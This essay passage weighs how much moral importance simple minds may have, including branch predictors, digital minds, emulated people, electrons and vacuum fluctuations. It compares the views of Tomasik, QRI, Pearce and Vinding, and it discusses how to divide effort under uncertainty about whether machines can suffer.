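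One reason to give small minds equal weight is that a signal's importance depends on the other signals in the same mind. In Tomasik's example, a man doing jumping jacks gets 50 "ouch" messages from his knee but barely notices the pain, because the exercise and the music produce 500 "I like this" messages. A snail that gets 50 "ouch" messages from an electric shock has only 5 pleasant ones, and the shock is one of its worst experiences in recent memory.

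But equal weight is hard to accept when applied to computers. Most processors contain a branch predictor, a small circuit that predicts which instructions a program will run next. If we think of it as an agent whose only goal is to predict correctly, each wrong prediction is the worst thing that can happen to it. Few people would count that the same as a zebra being eaten alive, which may be the worst thing that can happen to the zebra. Tomasik preferred to reduce the weight gradually as minds get simpler, rather than set a cut-off below which they count for nothing.

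He also doubted that the intensity of a feeling is just a number in memory. He thought a brain has to do a lot of "hedonic work" to produce a strong feeling, so a programmer who changed a reward from −10 to −10,000 wouldn't necessarily make the pain a thousand times worse. He said this was speculation, but if he was right, how much a machine suffers would depend on how much of the relevant processing it does, which investigators could at least try to measure.

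QRI would weigh suffering using the dimensions and symmetry of the mathematical object that represents the experience, but Johnson didn't say how to combine them. If Pearce is right about digital computers, they have no subject whose suffering could be counted. The chip might still contain tiny, separate experiences, but Pearce calls such a machine a zombie.

Tomasik worried about such specks when he considered whether electrons and atoms suffer. There are so many atoms that each would need only about 10<sup>−70</sup> of a person's importance for them to outweigh everyone on Earth. Future digital minds could vastly outnumber people, but Tomasik thought the suffering in fundamental physics would probably outweigh theirs in the long run. He assumed, generously, that intelligent computation would last for 10<sup>200</sup> years. Empty space would go on producing tiny quantum fluctuations for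 something like 10<sup>10<sup>10<sup>56</sup></sup></sup> years, so long that the fluctuations would dominate if given almost any weight above zero.

This argument doesn't depend on Tomasik's view of consciousness, because a realist who thinks there is only a tiny chance that a fluctuation can feel anything still has to multiply that chance by the same enormous number. The argument does depend on the physics, and Tomasik notes a 2014 proposal by Sean Carroll and colleagues that the fluctuations wouldn't happen in the empty universe of the far future.

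In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding replies that some people never feel pain because of rare genetic conditions. Their brains contain as many particles as anyone else's, so particles alone don't seem to be enough for suffering. He adds that pain in animals depends on particular genes and neural structures. Nobody wonders whether an electron wants to go to a concert so that it can tell its Instagram followers, because we know how much machinery such a wish requires. Suffering is less specific than that wish, but it also seems to need a good deal of machinery.

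The first argument is weaker against Tomasik than against someone who thinks that a person's feelings are the sum of their particles' feelings. In *Flavors of Computation*, Tomasik held that a whole brain has one kind of consciousness and its parts have others, so a cheerful person could contain unhappy electrons and never know. But in that case, nothing anyone feels could be evidence for unhappy electrons either. Tomasik counted them because he saw a resemblance between their behaviour and ours, as when two electrons "avoid" each other. If Vinding's second argument is right, this resemblance leaves out most of what makes pain bad.

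Vinding also objects that if we take one remote possibility seriously because the stakes are huge, we should do the same for the remote possibilities on the other side. For example, campaigning for electrons might distract people from worse suffering, or make everyone who worries about suffering look absurd. Once we include such possibilities, he says, it is no longer clear that simple systems deserve more attention than they now get. Tomasik shared some of this worry and wasn't sure that people who want to reduce suffering should promote concern for physics, even if they feel it themselves.

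### What would it cost to be wrong?

Tomasik thought one plausible way to divide his efforts was 10% for animals that clearly suffer, 25% for insects and other creatures that might suffer, 40% for the digital minds of the far future, and 25% for the most speculative possibilities, such as fundamental physics. If Pearce is right, much of the 40% will go to machines that feel nothing, when it could have gone to animals in pain now. Some of that effort might still help, because Vinding suggests that most future minds may be artificial but not digital, for example if engineers build them from living neurons, and work to stop people from mistreating artificial minds could protect these too. Pearce himself thinks that networks of living neurons in a laboratory could suffer.

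Tomasik's approach could also miss suffering. If suffering depends on the physics of the hardware, a machine might be in agony while running an ordinary spreadsheet, and someone who examined only the program wouldn't know.

QRI's possible mistake is to ignore digital minds that do suffer. Suppose a company runs a billion emulated people in miserable conditions, and a QRI supporter is 95% sure that digital computers feel nothing. The remaining 5% amounts to an expected 50 million people in misery. If the supporter rounds this down to zero and functionalism is true, a billion people suffer and their suffering is ignored. People often take a 5% chance seriously, as when they buy insurance or have a lump examined. Tomasik's bet on atoms, by contrast, depends on multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one.

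In the 2017 thread, Johnson wrote that wrongly treating something as able to suffer often has drawbacks, but is much less harmful than wrongly treating it as unable to. By that standard, QRI's supporters should oppose experiments that put emulated people through apparent agony, at least until someone can carry out the theory's unfinished steps for a computer.
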